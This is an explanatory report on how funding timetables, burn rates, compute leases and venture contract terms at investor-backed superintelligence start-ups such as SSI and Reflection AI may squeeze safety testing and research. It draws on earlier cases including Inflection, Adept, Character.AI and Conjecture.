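# Investor-backed superintelligence start-ups: how funding timetables and promised roadmaps affect safety work

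## The companies, their money and what counts as safety work

A neolab is a recently founded, researcher-led AI laboratory that raises large sums for basic research, often before it has a product. Ilya Sutskever founded the best-known one, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, just after leaving his job as chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They wanted to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task. Three months later, SSI had raised more than $1 billion in cash, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). By April 2025, investors valued the company at $32 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. SSI still had no product or revenue in July 2026, when the chipmaker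 Nvidia bought a further stake, according to Dina (2026), *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

Many others have followed. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns shares in several of these companies and so is not a neutral source, counts more than 40 neolabs with about $40 billion in total funding. Roughly $15 billion of that went to labs pursuing general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, the forecasting company FutureSearch names six of these labs as the ones with serious money: SSI, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop.

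### How a laboratory lives without customers

A company that sells nothing has to pay its staff and suppliers with money from investors, who get shares in return. Each sale of new shares is called a funding round. Founders usually call the first large one a seed round and later ones Series A, Series B and so on. The round also sets a price per share, and that price multiplied by the number of shares is the valuation, the notional price of the whole company. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* describes a deal in which Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The company could spend only the $1.1 billion. The new investors got about 22% of the company if the $5.1 billion includes their own money, and about 18% if it does not.

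Venture investors earn nothing until they can sell their shares, which may happen when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the start-up, which can leave investors with little. Radical Ventures says that most neolabs will not reach the frontier, meaning the small group of most capable models, but that one that does may pay for a whole portfolio. An investor who thinks this way would rather each company have a small chance of enormous success than become a modest, steady business.

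A company's burn rate is the cash it spends each month beyond what it earns. Its runway is the number of months it can continue before its cash runs out, calculated by dividing the cash by the burn rate. A laboratory with $1.2 billion that burns $50 million a month has a runway of 24 months. If more spending on experiments doubles its burn rate, the runway falls to 12 months.

Neolabs spend most of their money on compute, the processors and processor time they use to train and run their models. Radical Ventures says that compute typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending and that venture capital alone can rarely cover it. Many neolabs therefore have a supplier-investor, a chip or cloud company that owns part of the laboratory and also sells it compute. Nvidia is the most active of these. It invested in SSI and gave it access to Nvidia's newest processors as part of the same deal,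 and SSI said it would have ten times as much compute within 12 months.

Since a neolab has no sales to show, investors judge it by its people and its roadmap. A roadmap here means the research results, models or products a company has told investors or suppliers to expect, and their order or dates. Outsiders seldom see these roadmaps. In *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* (Jacobs and Dean), Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures says that Discovery Loop's founders showed his firm a set of slides a few weeks before they announced the company. Nvidia bought its stake in SSI after getting what NVIDIA (2026) called "rare access" to the laboratory's closely guarded research. What the two start-ups told these investors to expect, and by when, is not public.

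### Six companies

Private companies publish no accounts, so the sums below vary in reliability. Discovery Loop's is the most reliable, because its chief executive announced the $1.2 billion seed round on 2 December 2026 (Dean 2026, *Our Seed Round*) and Reuters reported the same figure that day. FutureSearch is the only source for Reflection AI's sum and for the exact AMI Labs figure, although Radical Ventures lists AMI among the companies with a round of $1 billion or more.

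Sources disagree on how much SSI has raised. Its two earlier rounds brought in about $3 billion. The companies did not disclose how much Nvidia paid in July 2026, but several outlets, including eWeek in *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), put it at $5 billion. That would bring the total to $8 billion, the figure FutureSearch gives. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), cites the database PitchBook for $7 billion before Nvidia's deal, which would mean $12 billion now. The Israeli business paper Globes also gives $7 billion in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), apparently including Nvidia's money, though its wording could also mean the total before the deal.

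Sources agree on one completed round for Thinking Machines Lab, $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion, which the finance site Parameter reports. Accounts of the next round vary. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. By September 2026 the reported figure was $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). In November the Russian business site rb.ru still described the company as preparing a $5 billion round, and added that a third of its team had left (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). The table excludes this money because it was still under discussion.

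In the last column, "open weights" means the company lets anyone download a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work. The company cannot undo such a release. A dash under "Staff" means none of these sources gives a headcount.

| Company | Founders and start | Raised by December 2026 | Staff | Goal | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross (left in 2025), Daniel Levy; June 2024 | About $8 billion per FutureSearch; other readings run from $7 billion to $12 billion | 33 on LinkedIn; over 50 per Globes | "One goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Nothing |
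| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI; February 2025 | $2 billion per Parameter | – | AI that users can personalise and control | Tinker, a service for adapting models; Inkling, its first open-weight model (July 2026) |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin; March 2024 | About $4.6 billion per FutureSearch | About 230 | Frontier models with open weights | Beam 1.0, its first open-weight model (October 2026) |
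| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind; late 2025 | $1.1 billion per City AM | – | AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data | Nothing reported |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta; late 2025 | $1.03 billion per FutureSearch | – | "World models", which predict how an environment will change | Nothing reported |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals, all formerly of Google; August 2026 | $1.2 billion per Dean | 43 | To automate machine learning, science and engineering | Nothing public; early results to a few companies |

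These are quite different businesses. Thinking Machines already has something to sell. Its model is meant for other firms to adapt, and *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company concedes Inkling is not the best model available. SSI has, on principle, released nothing. One of its investors said in August 2026, according to Globes, that a first language model was days away, but no launch has come to light since. FutureSearch doubts whether Discovery Loop belongs in the group, because it may use other companies' frontier models rather than build its own.

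All six are also small next to the companies they hope to catch. FutureSearch forecasts when each will first have one of the world's five best models, and its median dates run from April 2031 for SSI to June 2039 for AMI Labs. These dates are very uncertain (the range for SSI is 2027 to 2039), and the forecast suits AMI badly because the usual rankings of language models would not cover what it is building. FutureSearch also expects all six to have raised considerably more money by the end of 2028. If that is right, their founders will have to persuade investors again, in most cases long before the research has reached its goal.

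### Why the founders left

Disagreement about safety explains only some of the departures. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* attributes that fight to disputes over safety, including how fast to release the most advanced models. LeCun disagreed with Meta's leadership about the direction of research, and believes that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Silver has a similar objection to training on human text, and wants systems that discover things by trial and error. Dean's announcement focuses on what a small team can do with enough compute and the freedom to build quickly. It contains no complaint about Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, invested in the new venture. Of the six goals in the table, only SSI's mentions safety.

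Investor funding made it easier for researchers to leave their jobs. Radical Ventures observes that SSI's early rounds depended on the people it had assembled and what they were pursuing, rather than on anything they had demonstrated. A famous researcher with an unfashionable idea could once take it only to a university or a large company's research division, but could now also take it to an investor-backed start-up.

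Researchers were founding companies like these before the word neolab existed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a small group of researchers with an unproven idea, and in 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left it to found Anthropic after disagreements over safety. Both companies adopted unusual legal structures, which they have since altered. Both now have revenues in the tens of billions of dollars a year, and venture investors cite them as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. By Radical Ventures' count, the two together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT appeared, while neolabs raised about seven times as much in a single recent year. The same firm describes how Anthropic, outspoken on safety from the start, came to concentrate on coding, the most valuable commercial use of AI. Investors see that as a success story, but it is also the precedent to examine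 when asking how growth changes a safety-minded laboratory.

### What room for safety can mean

Safety work here means research on keeping AI systems controllable and harmless, testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and the power to delay a model because of the findings. People who argue about whether a start-up "leaves room for safety" often mean only one of these.

Safety research needs money, staff and compute, so headcount alone can mislead. Four full-time safety researchers would be almost a tenth of Discovery Loop's team, but with one per cent of its compute they could run few experiments on its largest models. It is harder to work out how much of SSI's budget counts as safety spending. SSI and Nvidia describe SSI's research as a route to AI that is both "powerful and robustly aligned", where aligned means that the system reliably pursues what its developers intend. SSI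 could fairly call its whole budget a safety budget if the same research really serves both aims, but very little of it should count if the research mainly makes the system more powerful. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case without seeing the research.

Testing before release needs time as well as people. Testers try to find out, for instance, whether a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users. The decisive tests need a finished or nearly finished model, so they come when customers and investors are waiting for it. Some companies publish a safety framework, which states in advance which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The tests matter more for models with open weights, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling and Reflection AI's Beam, because the company cannot recall copies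 that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct or withdraw it after release.

A company that releases nothing may still have systems that need testing, even without a release date to test them before. Discovery Loop says it has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, work to improve its models and infrastructure. Such a process could go wrong inside the company well before any customer saw a product. Laboratories like this one therefore have to test their systems before extensive internal use as well as before release.

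To delay a launch or halt a training run, a company needs someone with the authority to decide, such as a board or a founder with a majority of the votes, and enough money to absorb the delay. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But even a founder with complete control may be unable to afford to postpone a launch if the company has only three months of cash left.

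A laboratory can have safety research, testing or the power to delay without having the other two. It might employ excellent safety researchers whose warnings nobody has to heed, or have a strict rule about when to stop but nobody to run the tests that would trigger it. We therefore need to ask separately how much room is left for each when a company depends on its next funding round and has promised investors and suppliers particular results. We also need to ask whether the pressure comes from the money itself or from the terms and expectations attached to it.

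## How spending sets the timetable, and what happens when money runs short

A laboratory without revenue knows roughly when its cash will run out, and it has to raise more money well before then. For example, a laboratory with $1.2 billion that spends $50 million a month has a runway of 24 months. Its founders will want to sign a new funding round well before the cash runs out, because investors can dictate terms to a company that is about to miss its payroll. If they want six months of cash left when they sign, and the round takes six months from the first meetings to the arrival of the money, they need something to show investors by month 12.

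Higher spending cuts this working time by a larger proportion than it cuts the runway. If the same laboratory doubles its burn rate, its runway halves, but the time before the founders must start meeting investors falls from 12 months to zero. They would have to start raising money on the first day, with only the work they already had to show.

Six months is a reasonable assumption for how long a funding round takes. According to FutureSearch, Discovery Loop had not closed its seed round when it launched in August 2026. It announced the money on 2 December, about four months later, even with some of the best-known founders in the field. Thinking Machines was reportedly discussing its next round in September and still preparing it in November.

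Testing fits badly into such a timetable because the decisive safety tests fall in the last weeks before the founders want to show a model to anyone. If a training run fails or the processors arrive late, less time is left for the tests, and shortening them is one of the few ways to catch up. This can happen even if the founders care a great deal about safety. However, this is an inference from the arithmetic, and no neolab has published an internal schedule that would confirm it. Long-term safety research is less exposed to a single deadline because it runs alongside model training, but founders may cut the research budget to make the cash last longer.

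### Why investors pay in stages

Investors seldom pay for a whole project at the start, because paying in stages, which economists call staged financing, lets them stop. Founders know more than their investors about how the research is going, and they may want to continue a project that is scientifically interesting but will never make money. Founders must present new evidence at each funding round, and investors who find it unconvincing can stop funding the project, losing only what they have already put in.

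Paul Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested whether investors control founders more closely when the founders are harder to monitor. He examined the size of each funding round and the time until the next in a random sample of 794 companies that venture investors had backed between 1961 and 1992. Because private companies publish no accounts, he used typical figures for each company's industry instead.

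Funding rounds came closer together in industries with few tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, that investors could sell if a company failed. They were also closer together where companies spent heavily on research and where the stock market priced companies far above the book value of their assets. A little over a fifth of the companies in the sample eventually went public, about a quarter merged or found a buyer, and about one in six failed. The companies that went public had received more money, over more rounds, than the others, as one would expect if investors were using each round to drop the weaker companies.

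A neolab has few assets to sell, spends nearly everything on research and has a valuation based on hopes, so Gompers's results would predict short gaps between its rounds. Reflection AI fits the prediction. According to FutureSearch's separate forecast for the company, it had raised $130 million by March 2025, then raised $2 billion that October and roughly $2.5 billion in March 2026, with gaps of seven and five months. But its rising valuation may also explain the short gaps. Investors valued Reflection at about $545 million in March 2025, $8 billion in October and $25 billion, not counting the new money, in March 2026. Founders whose shares are rising that fast have good reason to sell more of them early, whether or not investors are trying to keep tight control over the company.

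Neolab investors can refuse to fund the next round, as could investors in the companies Gompers studied, although he did not study safety and those companies raised far smaller sums in a different era. This gives founders a strong reason to have visible progress ready by the next round, and a weaker reason to spend those months on work that would not affect the investor's decision. The contract determines what else the investor can do besides refusing more money.

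### Reflection AI's compute lease

Outsiders can estimate Reflection's spending better than that of the other neolabs because the main terms of its largest known expense are public. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $150 million a month to rent Nvidia processors at Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

The contract is not public, and reports of it rely on different sources. The Information reported the deal first, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX lands $6.3bn compute deal with Reflection AI* (2026). Reflection confirmed that it had signed a deal, but Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026) takes the payment terms from the broadcaster CNBC, which had seen materials describing them. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026) is the closest to an original disclosure,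 because it attributes the price and dates to a statement by Reflection on 22 June.

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is similar and better documented. SpaceX had to describe its large customers when it sold shares to the public, and Willison (2026) quotes the passage on Anthropic from SpaceX's filing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Reflection's reported terms have the same structure, which makes them easier to believe.

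The payments run from 1 July 2026 to the end of 2029 and total $6.3 billion over 42 months, about $1.7 billion more than Reflection has raised in total. A company can sign such a lease only because it can leave early. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either side may give 90 days' notice after the first three months. If so, Reflection initially committed to about six months of rent, or $900 million, and since October it has never owed more than about three further months, or $450 million.

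SpaceX can also give the same notice under the clause, and Reflection could then lose most of its compute within three months, possibly in the middle of a training run or a round of safety tests. Reflection has a second supplier, Nebius, a cloud provider in Amsterdam. *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies signed a contract worth more than $1 billion in July and that Nebius confirmed the deal. That contract also runs through 2029. Spread evenly, it comes to about $24 million a month, so it could replace only a small part of what SpaceX provides.

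### What a six-month delay would cost

Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion. Sacra, a company that sells data on start-ups, breaks the sum down into a $25 million seed round, a $105 million Series A and the two large rounds that followed. At $150 million a month, the SpaceX lease alone would use up the full $4.6 billion in about 31 months.

Reflection also has to pay Nebius, about 230 staff and all its other bills. Nobody outside the company knows the total. The middle row of the table assumes $50 million a month, and the other rows show how much the result depends on that guess. All three rows assume that Reflection had the full $4.6 billion when the lease payments began, that its spending stays level and that it earns nothing.

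| Assumed spending besides the SpaceX lease | Total burn rate | Runway | Cost of six more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $150 million a month | 31 months | $0.9 billion, 20% of all money raised |
| $50 million a month | $200 million a month | 23 months | $1.2 billion, 26% |
| $100 million a month | $250 million a month | 18 months | $1.5 billion, 33% |

On the middle assumption, holding back a model for six months to make it safer would use about a quarter of all the money Reflection has raised while investors waited for the result. The cash would last until the end of May 2028. If Reflection allowed six months to raise the next round and kept six months of cash in reserve, it would need something persuasive to show investors by the end of May 2027.

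According to FutureSearch, The Information reported that Reflection would release a first model in 2026 and a larger version in early 2027. The first, Beam, came out in October. If the larger model arrives on time, the founders will have it a few months before they need to show it to investors, but if it is six months late, they will be meeting investors without it.

The money could last for a shorter or longer time than 23 months. Reflection had already spent some of what it raised, because it had been paying staff and renting processors for more than two years before the lease began, and it grew from roughly 60 people to 230 in under a year. If it had spent a tenth of the total by July 2026, the 23 months would fall to 21. Investors also sometimes provide money in instalments, or compute instead of cash, so some of the total may not be available to spend freely.

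Revenue will probably cover little of Reflection's spending. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will be earning at a rate of $35 million a year, or about $3 million a month, at the end of 2027. Even the top of its range, $350 million a year, would cover less than a fifth of the SpaceX rent. Reflection has agreements with the US energy and defence departments and a project in South Korea that could bring in a large sum at once, but FutureSearch notes that none of them has a public price.

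A more basic objection to the $1.2 billion figure is that the company would spend most of the money anyway. While it holds back one model, its researchers can start on the next and its processors can keep training, so much of the spending during the delay is still useful. The figure is better read as how much of its funding the company uses while it waits to show its result. The true cost of the delay could be far lower if the tests occupy a few people and a small share of the processors, and if investors accept a private demonstration in the meantime.

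Reflection could also use its exit clause. If it gave notice on the first day of the delay, it would pay three months' rent instead of six, and the half-year would cost $750 million instead of $1.2 billion. But it would have almost no large-scale compute for the last three months, when it might need to retrain the model to fix problems the tests had found. Someone else might be renting the processors by the time it wanted them back.

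When Reflection AI announced its $2 billion round, it said the money would partly fund safety, evaluation and responsible deployment, but it didn't say how much would go to them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025). One per cent of the round would have been $20 million, or about four days of the company's rent at Colossus 2.

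Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, has tried to temper expectations of speed. Olson (2026), in *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race*, quotes him comparing models to big rocket ships, which take time to build. Investors may accept that, but the company had also been saying since February that its main model would arrive later in the year, and FutureSearch treated each repetition as a sign that the date might slip. People can judge a start-up by a date it has promised publicly, even if no contract required the promise.

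### Nvidia's talks with Reflection

Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. On 10 October the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in the company or buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Nvidia had already invested $800 million. October was also the first month in which either side could give notice on the SpaceX lease. No source connects these events, and Nvidia may simply have wanted a stronger model company. Still, a laboratory spending at this rate would have had good reason to hold such talks.

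One possible structure was a licence-and-hire deal, which could let Nvidia take on Reflection's staff and technology without a lengthy regulatory review, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). An article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋要“亲自下场”？*, listed the alternatives as more shares or more compute, and said that the two companies could agree within weeks or that the talks could collapse. Nvidia had used a similar licence-and-hire structure in a deal worth about $20 billion with the chip start-up Groq, and some of Groq's employees had just sued over it.

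No outcome has become public since. FutureSearch had said the central question about Reflection was whether it could build a frontier model before the lease or the burn rate forced a choice. A sale to Nvidia would be one such choice. It would end the company's dependence on funding rounds, and it would also let Nvidia, which earns its money by selling processors, decide when a model is safe enough to release.

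### Raising money after the autumn of 2026

Neolabs that need money now face a worse market than they did in the summer. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares fell further, and their main index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

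Neolabs have no listed shares, so the fall does not reduce their cash. It affects the price of their next round, because lower share prices reduce what venture investors can expect to get when they sell. Suppose a laboratory needs $2 billion. At a valuation of $25 billion before the new money, it would give up about 7% of the company, and at half that valuation about 14%. The founders can accept the lower price, raise less, or wait for a better price while their cash runs down.

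Neolabs pay for most things with investors' money, so debt affects them mostly through the companies that rent them processors, which often borrow to buy those processors. In late November the Bank of England warned that debt-funded AI spending was adding to risks in the financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in the year. If lenders become cautious, the companies that rent out processors may raise their prices, ask for payment in advance or end leases with customers that look unlikely to pay.

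Neolab funding can be circular, since a supplier that invests in a neolab can get its money back directly as payment for compute. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026), such deals raise the investor's reported earnings and concentrate risk among a few businesses. Nvidia's investment in Reflection returns slightly less directly, since Reflection pays SpaceX for compute and SpaceX buys the processors from Nvidia. A fall in demand for AI could therefore hurt a neolab, its investor and its compute provider at the same time.

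There are reasons to be less alarmed about funding. On 17 November, Nvidia, the most important supplier-investor, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It could fund every neolab round under discussion with a few weeks' profit. A weaker market might even help a start-up that rents processors, such as Reflection. If other customers gave up their processors and rents fell, Reflection could give 90 days' notice and sign a cheaper lease.

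Evidence from actual rounds since October is sparse:

- Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion on 2 December, after most of the fall in share prices. That shows that a famous team could still raise a very large sum, although its investors may have agreed on the price before November.
- Thinking Machines had not announced a completed round by the end of November, and Reflection's talks with Nvidia remain unresolved. Both could be ordinary delays.
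- Applied Compute, a younger AI company, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, according to Law360's *Latham-Led AI Startup Valued At $3.25B After Funding Round*. The news was out by 4 November, the day before the worst fall.
- Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, was considering a round at $70 billion to $80 billion at the end of October, up from $48 billion in September, as Dina (2026), in *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*, reports. It has customers, so it is a poor guide to companies without any.

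No neolab is known to have cut or cancelled a funding round because of the market. Companies rarely announce this, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the neolabs are raising money without trouble.

Money was already concentrating in a few companies before the autumn. Investors put $300 billion into start-ups worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and $188 billion of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving car company Waymo, according to *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, by the venture investors Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026). They point out that the remaining $112 billion was in line with recent quarters, so the four large companies had not left other start-ups short of money. But American investors were also making fewer and larger investments. In such a market, a neolab that falls out of favour may be unable to raise even a medium-sized round.

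### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

AI start-ups often fall out of favour even during a funding boom. When S&P Global revisited 14 generative AI companies that had been front-runners in early 2024, it found that nine had stalled and been overtaken. Of the ten that had raised the most by early 2024, three had gone bankrupt, been hollowed out or lost their teams to a larger company. During the same boom, AI companies raised more than $200 billion in a single year.

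Three well-known start-ups took the licence-and-hire route within five months of one another in 2024. All had raised large sums to build their own general-purpose models, and none is known to have been about to become unable to pay its bills. They illustrate how founders choose such a deal when they expect to need a much larger round next and would rather not raise it.

Inflection AI had the most explicit safety commitments of the three. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it as a public benefit corporation in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors that included Microsoft and Nvidia. A month later it was one of seven companies that promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would test its models before release. In March 2024, less than two weeks after Inflection launched its strongest model, Microsoft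 hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff. The Information reported that Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models.

Inflection remained responsible for its earlier promises after the staff left. Under a new chief executive, it turned to selling AI to businesses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed further commitments, including one to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Inflection is not among them. That may matter little if Inflection no longer builds frontier models.

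Microsoft had also made the same promises, and it did publish a framework. Suleyman's team therefore joined a company with written safety rules and far more money. There is no record of what happened to any particular safety project at Inflection. The British competition authority examined the deal and decided that it counted as a merger, but its job was to protect competition, so it had no reason to ask who would take over the safety work.

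Adept, which David Luan and two former Google researchers founded in 2022, raised about $415 million to build AI that could operate ordinary software on a person's behalf. Its safety case was mostly about design. In *Introducing Adept* (2022), the company said that the safest path to general intelligence was a system that works through existing tools and takes human feedback at each step. Adept had not signed the White House commitments, and it published little safety research that others could build on.

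Adept was also unusually frank about money. When Amazon hired Luan and much of the team and licensed the technology in June 2024, Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of attention to fundraising for its models. It chose to focus on its product instead. Luan went on to run an Amazon agents lab, and Amazon published a safety framework in 2025. There is no public sign that Adept's argument about human feedback shaped that framework, or that anyone dropped the argument.

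Character.AI's aftermath is the best documented, mainly because of lawsuits. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google after it declined, partly over safety concerns, to release a chatbot they had built there. Their start-up let people talk to invented characters and became very popular with teenagers. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and some of their researchers and licensed the company's models, in a deal The Wall Street Journal reported was worth $2.7 billion. In *Our Next Phase of Growth* (2024), Character.AI said that its goal of "personalized superintelligence" had once required it to train its own models, and that it would now make more use of other companies' models.

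The main safety problem at Character.AI concerned its existing users. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February. He died before the deal, so the deal cannot have caused the failings that the lawsuit alleged, but the remaining company had to address them. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Google said it had played no part in designing the product, but in May 2025 a judge allowed the claims against it to go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

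These deals show that a buyer can hire a start-up's staff without taking on its safety commitments. The buyer chooses which staff and technology it wants, and the start-up keeps its old promises, its users and its remaining team. For someone who joined or funded a laboratory because of its particular approach to safety, the result depends on the buyer. The deals do not show that safety work collapses when a start-up stops raising money. The researchers moved to large companies with safety teams, published policies and no need to find investors every year, which could easily be an improvement. Axios raised the possibility in 2025 that large companies could eventually acquire promising start-ups that lack resources, bringing their own former employees' ideas back in-house.

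### Conjecture's turn towards products

Conjecture is a closer comparison for a laboratory that wants to be paid for safety research itself. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in 2022. In *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (2022), Leahy presented it as a company for research on controlling advanced AI, backed by investors including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Gross co-founded SSI two years later. Conjecture planned from the start to earn money from products, so its later move towards them did not break a promise.

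Its early research has lasted. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A neural network often uses the same internal units to represent many unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the network is doing. They trained a second, simpler network to separate these mixtures into individual features, and tested the method mostly on artificial data where they already knew the right answer. Over the next two years it became one of the most widely used methods in the field, including at Anthropic.

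By then Conjecture had begun to move away from such work. In early 2023 Leahy and Alfour proposed *Cognitive Emulation*, a plan to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps people can follow. The company also launched Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool with no obvious connection to controlling superintelligence. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a group of anonymous critics writing as Omega (2023) put Conjecture's funding at roughly $10 million and argued that the company had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. The critics' anonymity makes their criticism harder to weigh.

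It is unclear whether a shortage of money caused the change. Leahy and Alfour said they made it because they no longer expected attempts to understand existing networks to make AI safe in time. But a company with about $10 million, a growing staff and an expensive new plan also evidently needed revenue, and both reasons could have contributed. The earlier research continued because the people who cared about it found a different kind of funder. Sharkey and Braun left and helped start Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, in 2023, and that year Sharkey co-authored a further paper that applied the method to real language models.

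## What investors and chip suppliers can require

Investors can refuse to fund a laboratory's next round, but most venture contracts also let them intervene earlier. The most direct way is through a seat on the board, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the company's strategy. Investors also negotiate vetoes over decisions such as selling the company or issuing new shares. These vetoes seldom cover research, but they can affect it indirectly. For example, a founder who wants to bring in a more patient investor may need the existing investors' consent to issue the shares.

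Information rights entitle an investor to receive regular accounts and budgets, and sometimes to question managers. Investors cannot change the research with these rights alone, but they will notice if the company stops delivering the results on its roadmap.

Venture investors nearly always buy preferred shares, which are paid out before the founders' ordinary shares when the company is sold or closes. Suppose investors pay $1 billion for 20% of a laboratory, with the right to take either their money back or 20% of any sale price. If a buyer pays $2 billion, 20% would be $400 million, so the investors take their $1 billion and everyone else shares the other $1 billion. If the buyer pays $1 billion, the founders and staff get nothing for their shares. The investors get more by taking 20% only if the price is above $5 billion.

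Investors can also hold back part of a promised sum until the company reaches a milestone. This term ties funding most directly to a roadmap. A safety problem that delays the milestone also delays the money, unless the contract allows for that.

### Terms in real venture contracts

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, measured how common such terms were. They read the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms, made between December 1986 and April 1999. The sample was not random, because the economists already knew the firms and most firms chose which deals to share. More than a third of the rounds went to companies without revenue. Investors committed a median of $4.5 million per round, which is tiny by neolab standards. Discovery Loop's seed round was more than 260 times as large.

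Investors held a majority of board seats in only 25% of cases, and founders did in 14%. In the other 61%, directors acceptable to both sides had the deciding votes. Investors had a majority of shareholder votes in 53% of rounds, and would have had one in 69% if the founders had missed every target and lost the shares that depended on them. In first venture rounds, which are the closest match to a neolab's seed round, investors controlled only 12% of boards and 41% of votes.

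Investors were better protected against losses. They ranked ahead of the founders in all but one of the deals. In 79% of the deals, they could demand their money back after a set period, typically five years. About a third of those contracts gave them control of the board or the right to sell the business if the company could not pay. If SSI's investors got such a right in its first large round in September 2024, with a five-year period, they could demand repayment from September 2029, but nobody outside the company knows whether they have it.

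Investors used milestone payments in 15% of all rounds and 20% of first rounds, holding back some of the promised money until the company met a condition. In two deals they paid only 5% at the start. The condition was more often an action, such as hiring an executive or finishing a new business plan, than a financial or technical result. Other terms could also be conditional. For example, one contract gave the investors a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Just over half of the conditions in the sample had a deadline, usually 12 to 18 months after the investment.

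In one example that is encouraging for safety work, some employees earned their shares when the US drug regulator approved a new medicine. Approval requires evidence that the drug is safe, so the milestone rewarded safety testing along with the other work. Investors in a neolab could similarly make a payment depend on an outside evaluation of the model, though no neolab is known to have such a term.

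The study's findings have mixed implications for how strict neolab contracts are likely to be. Investors were almost 30% more likely to have voting control when a company had no revenue, but 20% less likely when a founder had already taken a company public or sold one to a public company. Famous researchers may get similarly lenient terms because investors already know a lot about them and compete to fund them. In volatile, research-heavy industries, contracts also tied founders' shares less to explicit targets and more to the founders staying with the company. Kaplan and Stromberg suggest that targets measured real progress less well in those industries.

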